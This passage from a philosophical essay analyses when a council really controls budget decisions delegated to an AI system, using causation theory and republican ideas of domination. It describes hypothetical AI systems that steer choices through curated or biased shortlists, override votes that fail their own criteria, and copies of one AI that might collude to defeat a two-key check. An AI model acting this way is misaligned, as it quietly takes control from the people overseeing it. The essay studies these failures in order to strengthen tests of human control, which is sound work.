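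Shutdown is also a coarse form of control, because a request to stop or continue carries at most one bit of information. A council that can stop every bad payment may still be unable to obtain a good one. Carey and Everitt chose this restricted problem because they think it is probably key to the general one.

### Who writes the menu

Councils choose from a list more often than they operate an off switch. Suppose residents submit forty projects, the AI system shortlists four, the council picks one, and the system always funds that pick. The council would have got any of the four if it had preferred it. When tested only on the shortlist, this arrangement scores as well as the complying system, with 2 bits and a 100% match.

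The council has much less control when the test covers all forty projects. If the council is equally likely to favour any of them, full control would require log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. With a fixed shortlist of four, the members can transmit at most 2 bits, and their favourite is on the list only 10% of the time. The system has followed every request, but it has controlled the outcome by limiting what the members could ask for.

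Ferreira Ruiz helps explain how both results can be right. She argues that causal specificity has two independent components, connectedness and repertoire. Connectedness is roughly how closely changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect, and repertoire is roughly how many alternatives there are. The shortlist gives the council perfect connectedness but a small repertoire. A system that accepted requests for any of the forty projects but often funded the wrong one would give it a larger repertoire but weaker connectedness. A single score in bits combines the two, so the council cannot use it to tell whether it needs a longer list or a system that follows requests more reliably.

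Some selection is unavoidable, since seven part-time councillors cannot study every proposal, and town clerks drew up shortlists long before AI systems did. The council can still keep control if the list itself responds to what the members want. Suppose the members state their priorities in advance and the system uses them to compile the list. The members still see only four projects, but their favourite is among them, and so gets chosen, 90% of the time instead of 10%. The relevant counterfactual is whether a project missing from the list, such as the flood barrier, would have been on it if the council had preferred it.

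A varied shortlist can still give the members no control. A system biased towards a new bypass could offer it beside a clinic on land that floods, a school in a village with no children and a park under power lines. If the members wanted any one of these projects, they would get it, so the test on the shortlist again gives 2 bits. But the members are far more likely to want clinics in general than to want that particular clinic. If we instead vary which kind of project they prefer, they choose the bypass every time, and the score falls to zero. Neither counting the options nor checking that the list covers all four uses would reveal the problem.

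One remedy is to let the members add projects to the list. This works for projects they already know about, such as the flood barrier one of them has campaigned for. It does little for the other projects the system left out, unless the members hear about them from a source other than the system.

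## Human control when the outcome would have been the same anyway

A council can fail the simple test even though its members decide for themselves and their decision moves the money. This happens when the money would have gone to the same place if they had wanted something else. The test is too strict in this case, whereas it can be too lenient when a council picks from a rigged shortlist.

### A backup that never runs

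The ministry's hidden program would have sent the money to clinics if the members had voted for anything else. Philosophers use the word "preemption" for cases like this, where one process produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, though Suzy's gets there first. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, but we still want to say that her throw shattered it. Under the "but-for" test in law, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. This test therefore gives the wrong answer about Suzy, just as the simple test does about the council.

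One quick fix is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, distinguish a consequence-particular, which would have been a different event if it had come about by another route, from a consequence-universal, which can come about by many routes. If roads had won the vote, the ministry's program would have made a different payment to clinics, so the particular payment does depend on the vote. But this makes control too easy to establish. If a system pays clinics whether or not the council signs, and signing only triggers the transfer a day early, the signature still changes which particular payment occurs. The members want to control whether clinics get the money at all, which is a consequence-universal.

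### Missiles and sharks

*Responsibility in Context* (Whittle 2017) discusses a case from Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book in which Elizabeth launches a missile that devastates a city. If she had not, Carla would have launched one with the same consequences. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's cases, John sees a child drowning and decides to ignore the child. He does not know that sharks are circling near the shore and would have eaten him if he had jumped in.

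Most people think that Elizabeth is responsible for the destruction of the city, and that John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for the child's death. Yet neither could have prevented the outcome. If Fischer and Ravizza are right about both cases, an unavoidable outcome cannot by itself excuse anyone.

Their explanation divides the path to a consequence into two stages, from the person's reasons to the act and from the act to the consequence. Suppose that a mechanism of type M leads someone to do A, and that A brings about C through a process of type P. The person has guidance control of C if the mechanism is the person's own and there is some other act, A*, for which two conditions hold:

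1. M is moderately responsive to reasons, and in at least one situation in which it operates, the person has reason to do A* and does it for that reason.
2. (The person does A*, no idle trigger fires, and a process of type P runs) > C does not happen.

An idle trigger is an event that did not occur but would have started a causal chain leading to C. Carla's launch is one. If Elizabeth and Carla had both held back, the city would have survived, so Elizabeth meets the second condition. John does not meet it, because the sharks were already in the water.

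The council with the hidden program is in the same position as Elizabeth. The members' deliberation could have led them to vote for roads, and if they had done so while the program stayed idle, clinics would not have received the surplus. Joan, by contrast, knows that Elizabeth's missile is already on its way to Washington and can only deflect it to a less populous district. She is responsible for which district it hits, but not for its hitting the city. A council would be in Joan's position if it chose between two clinics after the ministry had already transferred the surplus to the health board.

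The weak point is the notion of a trigger. If John had jumped in, the sharks would have sensed him and attacked. Fischer and Ravizza deny in a footnote to the book that the sharks' sensing him is also an idle trigger, because John's own jump would have set it off. But a vote for roads would likewise have set off the ministry's program. If that disqualifies the program as a trigger, we may not hold it back, and the council fails the test after all. To avoid this, Fischer and Ravizza would have to say that the program starts something new, whereas the sharks only react.

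*Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* (Clarke 2011) disputes the same point with variations on the shark example. Suppose the sharks are in a pen, and a bad man would have opened the gate if John had tried to save the child. Fischer and Ravizza assess the case as if the gate would have stayed shut, and conclude that John is responsible for not saving the child. Clarke thinks John is no more responsible than he would be if a shark would have broken the gate by ramming it. He also argues that our judgement should not depend on whether a person or a machine would have produced such a change. That matters for AI-mediated decisions, where a program could replace a ministry official as the backup from one year to the next.

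In another variation, the sharks are loose, but a biologist would have lured them away if John had started swimming. John would then have succeeded, so he seems responsible for the child's not being saved. But the biologist never actually helped, and if we leave that help out when we imagine John swimming, as we do with the bad man's interference, John gets an excuse he does not deserve. A clerk could play the biologist's role for the council. Suppose the software rejects all payments for roads, but the clerk would have overridden the rejection at once. The members vote for clinics and leave the roads unrepaired. The simple test correctly shows that they could have had the roads fixed just by voting for it, but the repaired theory may imply that they had no control over the neglect.

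Clarke's tentative alternative, which applies only to omissions, is that people are responsible for not doing something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. With the ministry's program in place, the members could not have funded roads even if they had intended to. On Clarke's condition, they are therefore not responsible for leaving roads unfunded, though they may well be responsible for funding clinics. This sounds odd when there is only one surplus, but it is a fair description, because the members gave the money to clinics after the ministry had already ensured that it would not go anywhere else.

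### Freezing the backup

Halpern and Pearl approach preemption through causal models rather than through responsibility. In the version of 2015, X = x is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is another value of X, and a set of other variables, such that the outcome fails to occur if we give X the other value and freeze those variables at their actual values.
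3. X = x contains nothing superfluous, so no part of it meets the first two conditions alone.

The earlier versions allowed us to suppose, subject to further restrictions, that the other variables had values they did not actually have. Halpern now permits only freezing them at their actual values, because the difference between Suzy and Billy is that her rock actually hit the bottle and his did not.

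For the council, let H = 1 if the members vote for clinics, B = 1 if the backup is armed, F = 1 if the backup pays, and C = 1 if clinics get the money. Then

F = B and not-H, C = H or F.

In the actual case, H = 1, B = 1, F = 0 and C = 1.

| What we change | Backup pays (F) | Clinics funded (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| H = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 0, with F frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 0 | 0 | 1 |

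Changing the vote alone makes no difference, because the backup then activates. If we freeze the backup at its actual inactivity, the outcome depends on the vote again, so the vote caused the payment. Arming the backup did not cause it, because the clinics get the money as long as H = 1, whatever else we freeze. The third row isolates the route from the vote to the payment, much as an engineer disconnects one pump to check whether the other works. It is not a prediction, since the software would never produce that row while the backup is armed.

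The repair depends on the variable F. If we leave F out and write C = H or B, the outcome for each combination of vote and backup stays the same, but the vote alone is not a cause, because the armed backup, frozen at B = 1, still delivers the money without it. Only the vote and the armed backup together meet the definition. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) states that one event may cause another in one causal model but not in another. We can include F only if the backup's payment is a real step, separate from its being armed.

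The equations do not distinguish the council from John either. Let H = 1 now mean that John stays ashore, B = 1 that there are sharks, F = 1 that they attack him, and C = 1 that nobody saves the child. The sharks attack if they are there and John does not stay ashore, and nobody saves the child if John stays ashore or the sharks attack. These are the same two equations as in the council's case. If we hold fixed that the sharks did not attack, John's staying ashore counts as a cause of the child's not being saved, although nearly everyone thinks he could not have saved the child.

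Whittle avoids this by treating the sharks as part of the background rather than giving them their own variable. John's choice then makes no difference, so it is not a cause. But the ministry could also treat its armed program as background and conclude that the council's vote caused nothing. Whittle accepts that causal claims are true or false only relative to a context. In an example she borrows, a patient needs at least 100 mg of a drug to survive, could receive 0, 100 or 200 mg, and receives 100. The dose caused his survival if the alternative was 0 mg, but not if it was 200 mg.

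That may be the right account of the word "cause", but it is awkward for anyone who has to certify that a council is in control. Asking what each person's conduct produced separates the cases better. Elizabeth's missile reached the city and the council's instruction reached the bank, whereas nothing passed from John to the child. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which uses Halpern's definition, mentions a later theory by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens that combines production with dependence. Production supports the council's claim to have funded the clinics, but it is less useful for judging omissions, such as a council's failure to stop a payment.

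### Two orders at the same moment

In preemption only one process runs to the end, whereas in overdetermination both do. Suppose the software pays clinics if it receives an order from either the council or the AI system, which may issue its own orders. Both orders arrive at midnight, and either would have been enough. Neither process is idle, so we have nothing to hold back.

Fischer and Ravizza describe two assassins, Charlie and Betty, who act independently and whose bullets hit the president at the same instant. If Betty's shot excused Charlie, his would excuse her, and nobody would be even partly responsible for the death. They therefore suggest that we "bracket" the other shot when we judge each person, though they do not work out the details. On Halpern's definition, neither shot is a cause by itself, because the president would still have died if only one of them had not been fired.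 The two shots together are a cause, and each is part of it. Halpern observes that what we ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes in this sense.

The argument from Charlie and Betty carries over if we want to know who should answer for the payment, since the AI system's order should not let the council escape. It is less persuasive about control. As long as the system favours clinics, the members' order adds nothing and they cannot prevent the payment. The simple test wrongly suggests that their order did no work, but it correctly detects that the result was not in their hands alone. (A single member in a vote of five to two is in a similar position.)

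Two failures to act can also overdetermine an outcome. In a case from Carolina Sartorio that Whittle discusses, two people must press their buttons at the same moment to stop a chemical leak, neither does, and there is an explosion. Each seems responsible, though neither could have prevented it alone. But if one button is automatic and has jammed, the person who fails to press the other no longer seems responsible for the explosion. Sartorio attributes the difference to the second failure being mechanical rather than human.

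Suppose the surplus goes to clinics by default unless both the council and the AI system object, and neither does. Is the system like the other person or like the jammed button? Whittle doubts that the distinction between agents and things is what matters. John would still be responsible if the only obstacle in his way had been one old, lazy, well-fed shark, although a shark is no more an agent than a jammed button is. How likely the obstacle was to stop him seems more important. On that reasoning, we can judge the council's responsibility without first deciding whether the system is an agent. The council shares responsibility if the system examined the payment and might well have objected, and is excused if the system's objection function had crashed.

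### A rule that outlasts the wish

In January, the members expect developers to lobby them all summer, so they adopt a rule that the AI system will pay the surplus to clinics in September and that no later vote can change this. By September, five of the seven members want to fund parks instead. The system pays the clinics, as it would have done whatever the members wanted by then.

Holding a variable fixed does not help here, because no causal path leads from the September wishes to the payment. There is no backup cause masking their influence, and under Halpern's definition they are not a cause of the payment. If the council controls the payment, it does so through its January decision, when a different preference would have led to a different rule.

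The council that bought a clinics-only system in the spring also got its way at an earlier date, but it did not foresee that it might change its mind. The January council did foresee this and acted so that the change would have no effect. It wanted the outcome not to depend on its later wishes, and if that counted as a loss of control, so would every binding contract. The simple test goes wrong when the person applying it picks September as the date for testing the council's wishes merely because the payment happened then.

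Precommitment of this kind has limits. If an election replaces four members in May, a majority of the people the rule binds never agreed to it, and the old council now controls the new one. Reasons may also arise that nobody considered. The members wanted protection from lobbyists, and if the bridge collapses in July, it is doubtful that their January decision covers the case.

Using an AI system to apply the rule adds a further difficulty, because the system has to interpret the rule. Deciding whether a van that offers eye tests counts as a clinic matters little, but deciding what counts as an emergency matters more if the rule makes an exception for emergencies. The more such questions the system settles, the less the members can claim that their January decision produced the payment.

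### Actual causes, including what was absent

Sartorio's own theory of control, in her book *Causation and Free Will* (2016), tries to avoid choosing which possibilities to hold back. Cyr's *Review of Carolina Sartorio's Causation and Free Will* quotes her claim that freedom is "exclusively a function of the relevant actual causal sequences". On this view, if two councils fund clinics through exactly the same causes, they are equally free in doing so, even if one of them has a hidden program in its software that did nothing.

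Sartorio makes room in such a theory for responsiveness to reasons, which seems to be a matter of counterfactuals, by arguing that the actual causes of a free act include more than we usually notice. The long waiting lists helped to cause Ruth's vote for clinics, but so did the absence of a failed bridge inspection and the absence of a dangerous school roof. Her sensitivity to reasons consists in these absences helping to cause her vote. A member who signs every proposal unread might cast the same vote, but the absence of a failed inspection would not be one of its causes.

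This requires a particular view of causation. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Causation and Free Will*, Sartorio relies on four features:

- Absences can be causes and effects.
- Causation is not transitive, so a cause of a cause need not be a cause of the final effect.
- Causation is extrinsic, so whether one thing causes another can depend on what lies outside the process that connects them.
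- Causes make a difference to their effects, but in a weaker sense than that the effect would not have occurred without them.

The third feature could explain why John's staying ashore does not cause the child's not being saved, since the sharks are outside any process that connects the two. But it complicates the comparison of the two councils. If surroundings can affect what causes what, the hidden program might change the causes of the payment even though it stayed idle. To find out whether it does, we need a theory of causation, which Sartorio (2018) deliberately does not supply. She says that freedom depends only on the actual causal sequence and the facts underlying it, and that she does not know which theory of causation is right. If Halpern's is right, the counterfactual with the frozen backup would matter after all, as the reason the vote counts as a cause.

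Moya Espí, in *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals*, objects that treating absences as causes is highly contentious, and that if counterfactuals are not fundamental to explaining freedom, actual causes do not seem to be either. One could answer the first objection by saying that absences explain Ruth's vote without causing it. The second is harder to dismiss, because the only clear reason to count the absence of a failed inspection, but not the absence of a comet, as a cause of Ruth's vote is that she would have responded to a failed inspection.

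Whittle (2018) suggests that Sartorio's account of sensitivity may not fit Frankfurt's cases, which were the main reason for adopting a theory of this kind. If a failed inspection would have prompted a backup to act on the members' minds and make them vote for clinics anyway, it is no longer obvious that the absence of a failed inspection helped to cause their vote. The ministry's program avoids this problem because it acts only after the vote.

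Even if Sartorio is right about what control consists in, checking for it requires counterfactuals. To find out whether the absence of a failed inspection influenced an AI system's recommendation, the obvious method is to add a failed inspection to the system's input and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Which process produced the decision?

With the ministry's program, the process that actually produced the payment is easy to identify, because the software logs a payment on the council's instruction and none from the backup. When the members reach their decision together with an AI system, there may be no such record.

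Suppose the members already favour clinics (D = 1), the system's report recommends clinics (R = 1), and they vote for clinics (V = 1). They might have got there in any of these ways:

| Procedure | Equations | Cause of the vote, on Halpern's definition |
|---|---|---|
| They vote for clinics if they favour them, and otherwise open the report and follow it | G = R and not-D; V = D or G | Their own view |
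| They vote for clinics if the report recommends them, and otherwise debate and follow their own view | K = D and not-R; V = R or K | The recommendation |
| They weigh both at once, and either is enough for clinics | V = D or R | Both together |

All three procedures give the same vote for every combination of view and recommendation, because clinics lose only if neither the members nor the report favours them. We therefore can't identify the procedure by changing the members' views or the system's recommendation and looking at the vote. The procedures differ in the intermediate steps, G and K, so to tell them apart we have to know whether anyone opened the report and whether there was a debate.

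Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was, and that the two main theories in the Halpern–Pearl tradition break this rule. If we apply the rule here, members' word that they had already made up their minds is not enough to rule out the recommendation as a cause. Without evidence that they didn't open the report, we should presume that it contributed to their decision.

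The council could collect some of this evidence by having each member write down a choice before opening the report. That would show that the members had views of their own, but not that those views decided the vote, since a member may write "clinics", read the report, forget the note and follow the recommendation. Often the member's own reasoning and the report's influence will not be separate processes. For example, a member who half favours clinics may become convinced after reading in the report that waiting times have doubled.

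Each repair assumes an answer to this question. Fischer and Ravizza have no rule for telling types of process apart, just as they have none for mechanisms. Halpern's account requires someone to choose the variables, and Sartorio's requires knowing what the actual causes were. The simple test avoids the question because it uses only preferences and outcomes, but for the same reason it cannot detect preemption.

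The answer would be clear if the members never opened the report when they already agreed. Their own view would then be the only cause of the vote, but they would know less about what they were doing. Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* uses causal models to define responsibility by two conditions, that the action caused the outcome and that the agent was in some way aware of the action's possible moral consequences. A council that ignores the report meets the causal condition more clearly than one that studies it, but may not meet the awareness condition, for instance if the report contains the only warning that the new clinic will have no nurses.

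## Responsiveness that depends on someone else's permission

When the council votes for clinics and the ministry's hidden program stays idle, residents can fairly hold its members responsible for the payment. But a resident who wants potholes filled would waste her time lobbying the council, because the ministry has already ensured that roads will get nothing.

Suppose the program has been in place for ten years, and the members wanted clinics every year. In the eleventh year they vote for roads, and clinics get the money again. Only the members' wishes have changed, so they also lacked any power they lack now during the first ten years, when they were responsible for every payment. Fischer could accept this, since he thinks responsibility requires guidance control and not the power to bring about an alternative. But he designed that standard for praise and blame, which mostly concern what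 people have already done. Frankfurt could dismiss Black because a threat that nobody used doesn't explain what Jones did. A council that hands its decisions to an AI system wants to know what will happen if it changes its mind, and for that purpose the unused threat may be the most important fact about the arrangement.

### A tolerant standby controller

Black and the ministry are standby controllers, meaning that they step in only if others don't choose what the controllers want. The simple test detects the ministry's program, but only because the ministry insists on clinics. If the ministry accepted more uses, the program would let a vote for any of them stand and otherwise send the money to clinics. If the council is equally likely to want any of the four uses, its scores for information and match rise with the number of uses the ministry accepts.

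| Uses the ministry accepts | Information | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | 0 bits | 25% |
| Clinics, schools | 0.81 bits | 50% |
| Clinics, schools, parks | 1.5 bits | 75% |
| All four | 2 bits | 100% |

The ministry has the same access to the payment software in every row. In the last row the council passes the simple test perfectly, but it would be back in the first row if the minister changed her mind. The test is measuring the ministry's tolerance, which we could easily mistake for the council's control.

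Political philosophers call the situation in the last row domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a discretionary power to interfere with other people's choices, whether or not anyone uses that power. Philosophers who object to it call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the word to *dominatio*, a Roman slave's dependence on a master's will, however much freedom the master allowed. In his modern example, an employer could fire an employee for speaking out about politics but lets her speak freely at election time, so she has that freedom only with the employer's permission.

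Republicans hold that people subject to a master's will are unfree even if the master is kind. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, quote the seventeenth-century writer Algernon Sidney, for whom "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". A benevolent ruler who polls his subjects every spring and gives them whatever most of them want is such a master on a larger scale. The subjects' preferences determine the outcome over a very wide range, but the ruler could end the practice at any time.

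An AI system could be in the ruler's position. Suppose the council's system scores each of the four uses by its own criteria and carries out the council's vote only if the chosen use scores above a minimum. This year all four do, so the system has carried out every vote. Then an update changes the criteria, parks fall below the minimum, and a vote for parks no longer has an effect. Before the update, the members could not tell from the payments whether the system would carry out any vote or only votes for uses that met its minimum.

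### Is anything missing before the master acts?

Ingham and Lovett use examples to argue that a master's power can change what people do even when he doesn't use it. They are answering people who, like Isaiah Berlin, think of freedom as the absence of interference and so can say that nobody has lost anything until the master steps in. In one example, a slave flatters and pleads with her owner because he might turn against her plans. In another, a wife under traditional family law may be certain that her husband will let her take a job, but employers who don't know this will not recruit her, so she has less reason to train. Similarly, a builder might not draw up plans for a school if the AI provider could stop the payments, and the council might hesitate to criticise the provider shortly before the contract is due for renewal.

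These effects are real, but the council's control would be incomplete even without them. If nobody knew about the provider's power, nobody would flatter the provider or hold back a bid, but it would still have the final say over the money. Pettit says that people who learn only afterwards that they were in someone's power were dominated all along. That is right for control at least, since the members' beliefs about an override don't affect what it can do.

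Pettit's paper compares the republican diagnosis with that of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who finds masters objectionable because they make others their inferiors. A powerful person can avoid this by not using or welcoming the power, and a weaker one by refusing to submit. Kolodny also thinks that only human beings can make someone inferior, because it makes no sense to rank a person below a corporate body. He would presumably say the same of software and direct the complaint at the people who own it. Pettit objects that, on this view, all would be well in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* if Torvald had only goodwill towards his wife, Nora, even though the law would still let him rule her life.

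A council that wants to know whether it controls its budget needs to know who has power over the budget, whatever their rank. A provider that can override the council has the same power whether it is apologetic or proud. Kolodny may still be right that lower rank is what hurts most in having a master.

### Influence and control

In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit asks whether people who rely on a state to protect them from one another have merely acquired a bigger master. He answers that the state does not dominate them if they share equally in controlling it. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, he bases a state's legitimacy on control rather than benefits, so a benevolent ruler could not claim legitimacy on the ground that he benefits his subjects.

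In the chapter *Democratic control*, Pettit treats control as more than influence. People have influence if they make a difference to what happens, and control if their influence also pushes events in a direction they find acceptable. The scrambling system gives the council as much influence as possible but no control, because it never funds the use the council wants.

Pettit requires that the influence be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Individualised influence is equally accessible to each person, so a council whose system accepts instructions only from the mayor's account doesn't meet this condition. Influence is unconditioned if it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the government or anyone else. The benevolent ruler's subjects lack unconditioned influence, and so does the council in the last row of the table. Efficacious influence is strong enough that people who dislike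 a result have no good reason to blame it on a hostile will.

Pettit explains the last idea with what he calls the tough-luck test. Suppose the authorities decide to build a prison near your home. You should have reason to think that this was bad luck, and that a properly working procedure would have chosen the site even if nobody in charge had anything against you. The test is itself a counterfactual:

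(nobody in authority is hostile to you, and the procedure works properly) > the prison is built near your home.

This can be true even when hostility produced the decision. An official with a grudge may have chosen the site before the procedure reached the same result. Pettit accepts this, and says that a decision can pass even if hostility played some part in it. The neighbours then have a complaint against the official but not against the system of control, which would have protected them from a worse result. This seems the right division for assessing an institution. The question is now far from Frankfurt's, because someone judging the official's conduct would care mainly about what actually motivated him.

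### Controlling what one leaves alone

Suppose the council's system has made 400 small payments in two years, and the members have reversed three. Pettit's idea of virtual control explains how they could have controlled the other 397, provided they would have intervened if they had objected.

The members are then standby controllers themselves. They relate to the system as Black relates to Jones, and it would be inconsistent to say that they control the payments they leave alone but that the ministry does not control the votes it leaves alone. If standing by is a way of controlling, several parties can stand by over the same payment, and we have to ask whose intervention would prevail. The members can reverse the system's payment, but the provider may be able to cancel the reversal, and a court may be able to order the provider to carry it out. The council's decision prevails if it is entitled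 to that order, but if the court would help only as a favour, the council depends on the court's permission instead of the provider's.

The three reversals are weak evidence on this point. They show that the provider tolerated three reversals, perhaps because they were rare and cost it nothing. What the members need to know is whether a longer conditional is true:

(the system makes a payment the members do not want, they reverse it, and the provider objects) > the reversal takes effect.

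A council could learn more by reversing a payment that the provider cares about, such as one to the provider's own subsidiary. But this would only show how the provider behaves with its present aims. To find out what the provider could do with different aims, the council would learn more from the contract, the access rights and the law.

Refusing someone's request does not always mean dominating them. Ingham and Lovett report an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without twenty-four hours' notice. When she asks for it that evening, he refuses. Her wish has no immediate effect, but Bob does not dominate her, because he is following her instruction and she can have the key the next day. An AI system that delays a large payment for a day because the council told it to is in the same position. If Bob could also decide to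 keep the key after the notice had expired, Andrea could get it back only with his permission. To tell the two situations apart, we should test whether the decision responds to a preference that has lasted long enough to go through the agreed procedure, rather than to a momentary wish.

### Could some coalition always dominate?

If a mere power to interfere takes away control, it may seem that nobody has ever had any. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, presses this against Pettit. His argument has two premises:

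1. The government will dominate the people unless the people have the power to resist it.
2. If the people have the power to resist the government, they also have the power to dominate any individual.

So each citizen is dominated either by the government or by the people. Kolodny goes further, saying that for republicans a will dominates you if it could interfere with you, and that this applies to any sort of will, including that of a group that has not yet formed. He finds it quite plausible that you would suffer interference if every other will decided to interfere with you. By this reasoning, the council would also be dominated, since the provider, the bank and the ministry could all agree at any time to stop following its instructions.

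Republicans cannot simply reply that such a conspiracy is improbable, because they do not accept that excuse for the kindly master, who is also unlikely to interfere. They also cannot say that an unorganised crowd has no powers, because then the people could not control the government.

Ingham and Lovett answer by defining more exactly what it is to be able to frustrate someone's choice. Let v be how much a person A values stopping B from doing something, and c what it would cost A to intervene. A has the ability if

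(i) B would refrain if A intervened, even if B wanted to go ahead, and

(ii) A would intervene if A wanted B to refrain and cared enough, so that v exceeded c.

One person who has the means to intervene will normally meet the second condition, but a group may not. In the paper's model, two people can stop B only if both contribute, and each loses c by contributing. For the council, imagine that the provider can cancel a payment only if two engineers enter their separate keys at the same moment. Suppose each engineer values stopping a payment for roads at 5 and counts the risk of a reprimand for entering a key as a loss of 2. If both enter their keys, each gains 3. If only one does, that engineer loses 2 and the payment goes ahead. If neither does, the payment also goes ahead, but neither engineer loses anything.

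Each engineer therefore does best to enter the key if and only if the other will. Two stable patterns are possible. In one, both enter their keys whenever they both care enough. In the other, neither ever does, however much they care, because each correctly expects the other to do nothing. Ingham and Lovett call a group in the first pattern a team, which has the ability to interfere, and a group in the second a mere multitude, which does not.

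Simpson imagined villagers in India who could together stop a Dalit, a member of the lowest social group, from breaking a caste norm, but who all now reject caste. He thought republicans would have to say that the villagers still dominated the man. Ingham and Lovett reply that whether they do depends on what people believe about one another. If everyone knows that everyone rejects caste, a villager who privately changed his mind would expect no help and do nothing, so the villagers are a multitude and do not dominate the man. If everyone instead expects that some people will enforce such norms, villagers who changed their minds would count on one another's help. The man is then dominated even if everyone present is on his side.

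The same account leaves room for popular control, because elections, protests and a sense of civic duty can turn citizens who share an interest in restraining officials into a team. It is a good answer to the claim that domination is everywhere, but the protection it describes is uneven because it relies on people being unsure what others will do. If the two keys belonged to two copies of the same AI system, each copy might predict the other's behaviour well by working out its own. A rule meant to require agreement between two independent people would then offer much less protection than it appears to.

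Pettit replies by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the possibility that such an agent might appear. An employer who can fire you has power over you today, however unlikely they are to use it. Strangers who might one day form a gang give you reason to worry in proportion to how probable that is, but they don't have power over you yet. Pettit adds that agents must know about their resources to have the power to interfere. A provider that has forgotten an old administrator account with full access would therefore not dominate the council until someone remembered the account. This may be correct about domination, but it would do little to reassure a council that knew one search of the provider's files could restore the power.

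Pettit replies to Simpson that the people need not be able to do everything a government can. Some groups can make plans for whatever situation arises, like a town council looking for ways to reduce dangers on the roads or the beach. Others can only follow plans they already have, like lifeguards responding to a swimmer with cramp. The people who check a government are like the lifeguards, since they have procedures for voting officials out and taking them to court but none for persecuting a neighbour. Similarly, drivers' joint ability to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road does not give them a joint power to attack cyclists.

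Kolodny thinks the people could do harm simply by ceasing to check the government. Pettit answers that having a plan for checking the government doesn't give people a plan for stopping together. His answer is convincing for millions of strangers, but less so when the check belongs to a few people in one room, who could easily agree to stop. Pettit also acknowledges that people can sometimes use their ordinary procedures to change the constitution itself, as he thinks Americans did in 1787. He calls this a power they might come to have, not one they already have, but the difference between the two is small.

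### Which wills may we ignore?

Even an effective law would not stop someone who wanted to keep a housemate indoors so badly that he would accept a long prison sentence. Ingham and Lovett use the name "strong republicanism" for the view that we must consider every logically possible motive, and they reject it because it implies that nobody could ever be free. On their moderate view, we may ignore a motive when nothing significant would change if it became common knowledge that the person did not have it. Common knowledge means that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The housemate's motive can be ignored because housemates already live as though neither would go to prison to lock the other in. But a slave whose owner need only walk across the lawn to have her punished would live very differently if everyone knew that he would never do so.

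This criterion has an awkward result for a trusted AI system. Suppose the members, the builders and the residents all assume that the provider will never use its override, and take no precautions against it. An announcement that the provider was certain never to use it would then change nothing. Under the criterion, we could ignore the possibility of a hostile provider and conclude that the council is not dominated, even though the provider could take over the budget with one command. A beloved master could pass too if everyone trusted him completely. It would be better to ask how difficult or risky interference would be for the person interfering, and whether anyone could block or reverse it.

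Christian List and Laura Valentini defend a variant they call freedom as independence. Like republicans, they want constraints to be absent across many possible situations, but they don't exempt just constraints. Republicans deny that a law under proper popular control makes people unfree, whereas List and Valentini think such a law still constrains people, even if it is good. According to Ingham and Lovett, List and Valentini would rather describe the size and shape of the set of situations in which a person is unconstrained than declare the person free or unfree.

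Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, judges that freedom as independence is impossible because it tries to avoid the unavoidable trade-off between being free from interference and being protected against it. Protection requires laws and people to enforce them, which is itself interference. Moen thinks republican freedom may be possible, but finds its requirement of protection too vague to be sure. List and Valentini's proposal is still useful for a council. Knowing that its instructions would survive any change of mind by the provider's sales department, but not by the provider's chief engineer, is more useful to the council than being told only that it is or is not in control.

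### Changing the controller's will

The objections suggest how to strengthen the simple test. Let Wⱼ be what party j wants, where a party may be the AI system, its provider, the ministry, the bank or any team that these could form without much difficulty. The strengthened test requires that

F = x under do(P = x, Wⱼ = w),

for each of the four uses x, each party j, and each will w that we may not ignore.

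We change what the council and one other party want, but keep everyone's powers the same, including the contracts, the access rights and the law. The council passes if its preferred use gets the money in every case. The simple test changed only P, so a tolerant ministry stayed tolerant throughout. We now also consider a ministry that wants only clinics, so the last row of the table fails.

Kolodny asked what would happen if everyone's will changed at once, a test that no arrangement could pass. An arrangement can pass if only one party's will changes at a time. Suppose a provider's AI system prepares payments, a bank makes them on the council's signed instruction, and an auditor compares the two. If the provider turned hostile, the council could instruct the bank directly. If the bank turned hostile, the auditor would report the missing payment and the council could recover it in court. But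 if the provider bought the bank and hired the auditor, the three would form one party, and the council could lose control without any change in the software.

Pettit counts anything as an agent if it reliably brings about a goal in varying circumstances and is guided by its representations of those circumstances. He has people, states and companies in mind, but an AI system that searched for ways to bring about a certain allocation would also meet his definition. We can therefore speak of what such a system wants, though it may seem odd. Imagining a change in its will means supposing that training or an update had given it another goal. A program that only adds up votes has no goals to change, so we can turn directly to whoever could rewrite it.

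### What the stronger test costs

Someone has to decide whatever an instruction leaves open. The instruction "clinics" does not settle which clinic, how many nurses or which builder. Ingham and Lovett point out that popular control moves discretion from officials to the majority without eliminating it, and that officials will decide whatever the majority does not. They suggest that republicans may have to concede that some domination remains and weigh it against the benefits of discretion. A delegate that could never depart from the council's wishes would need an instruction for every case, so delegating would save the council very little work.

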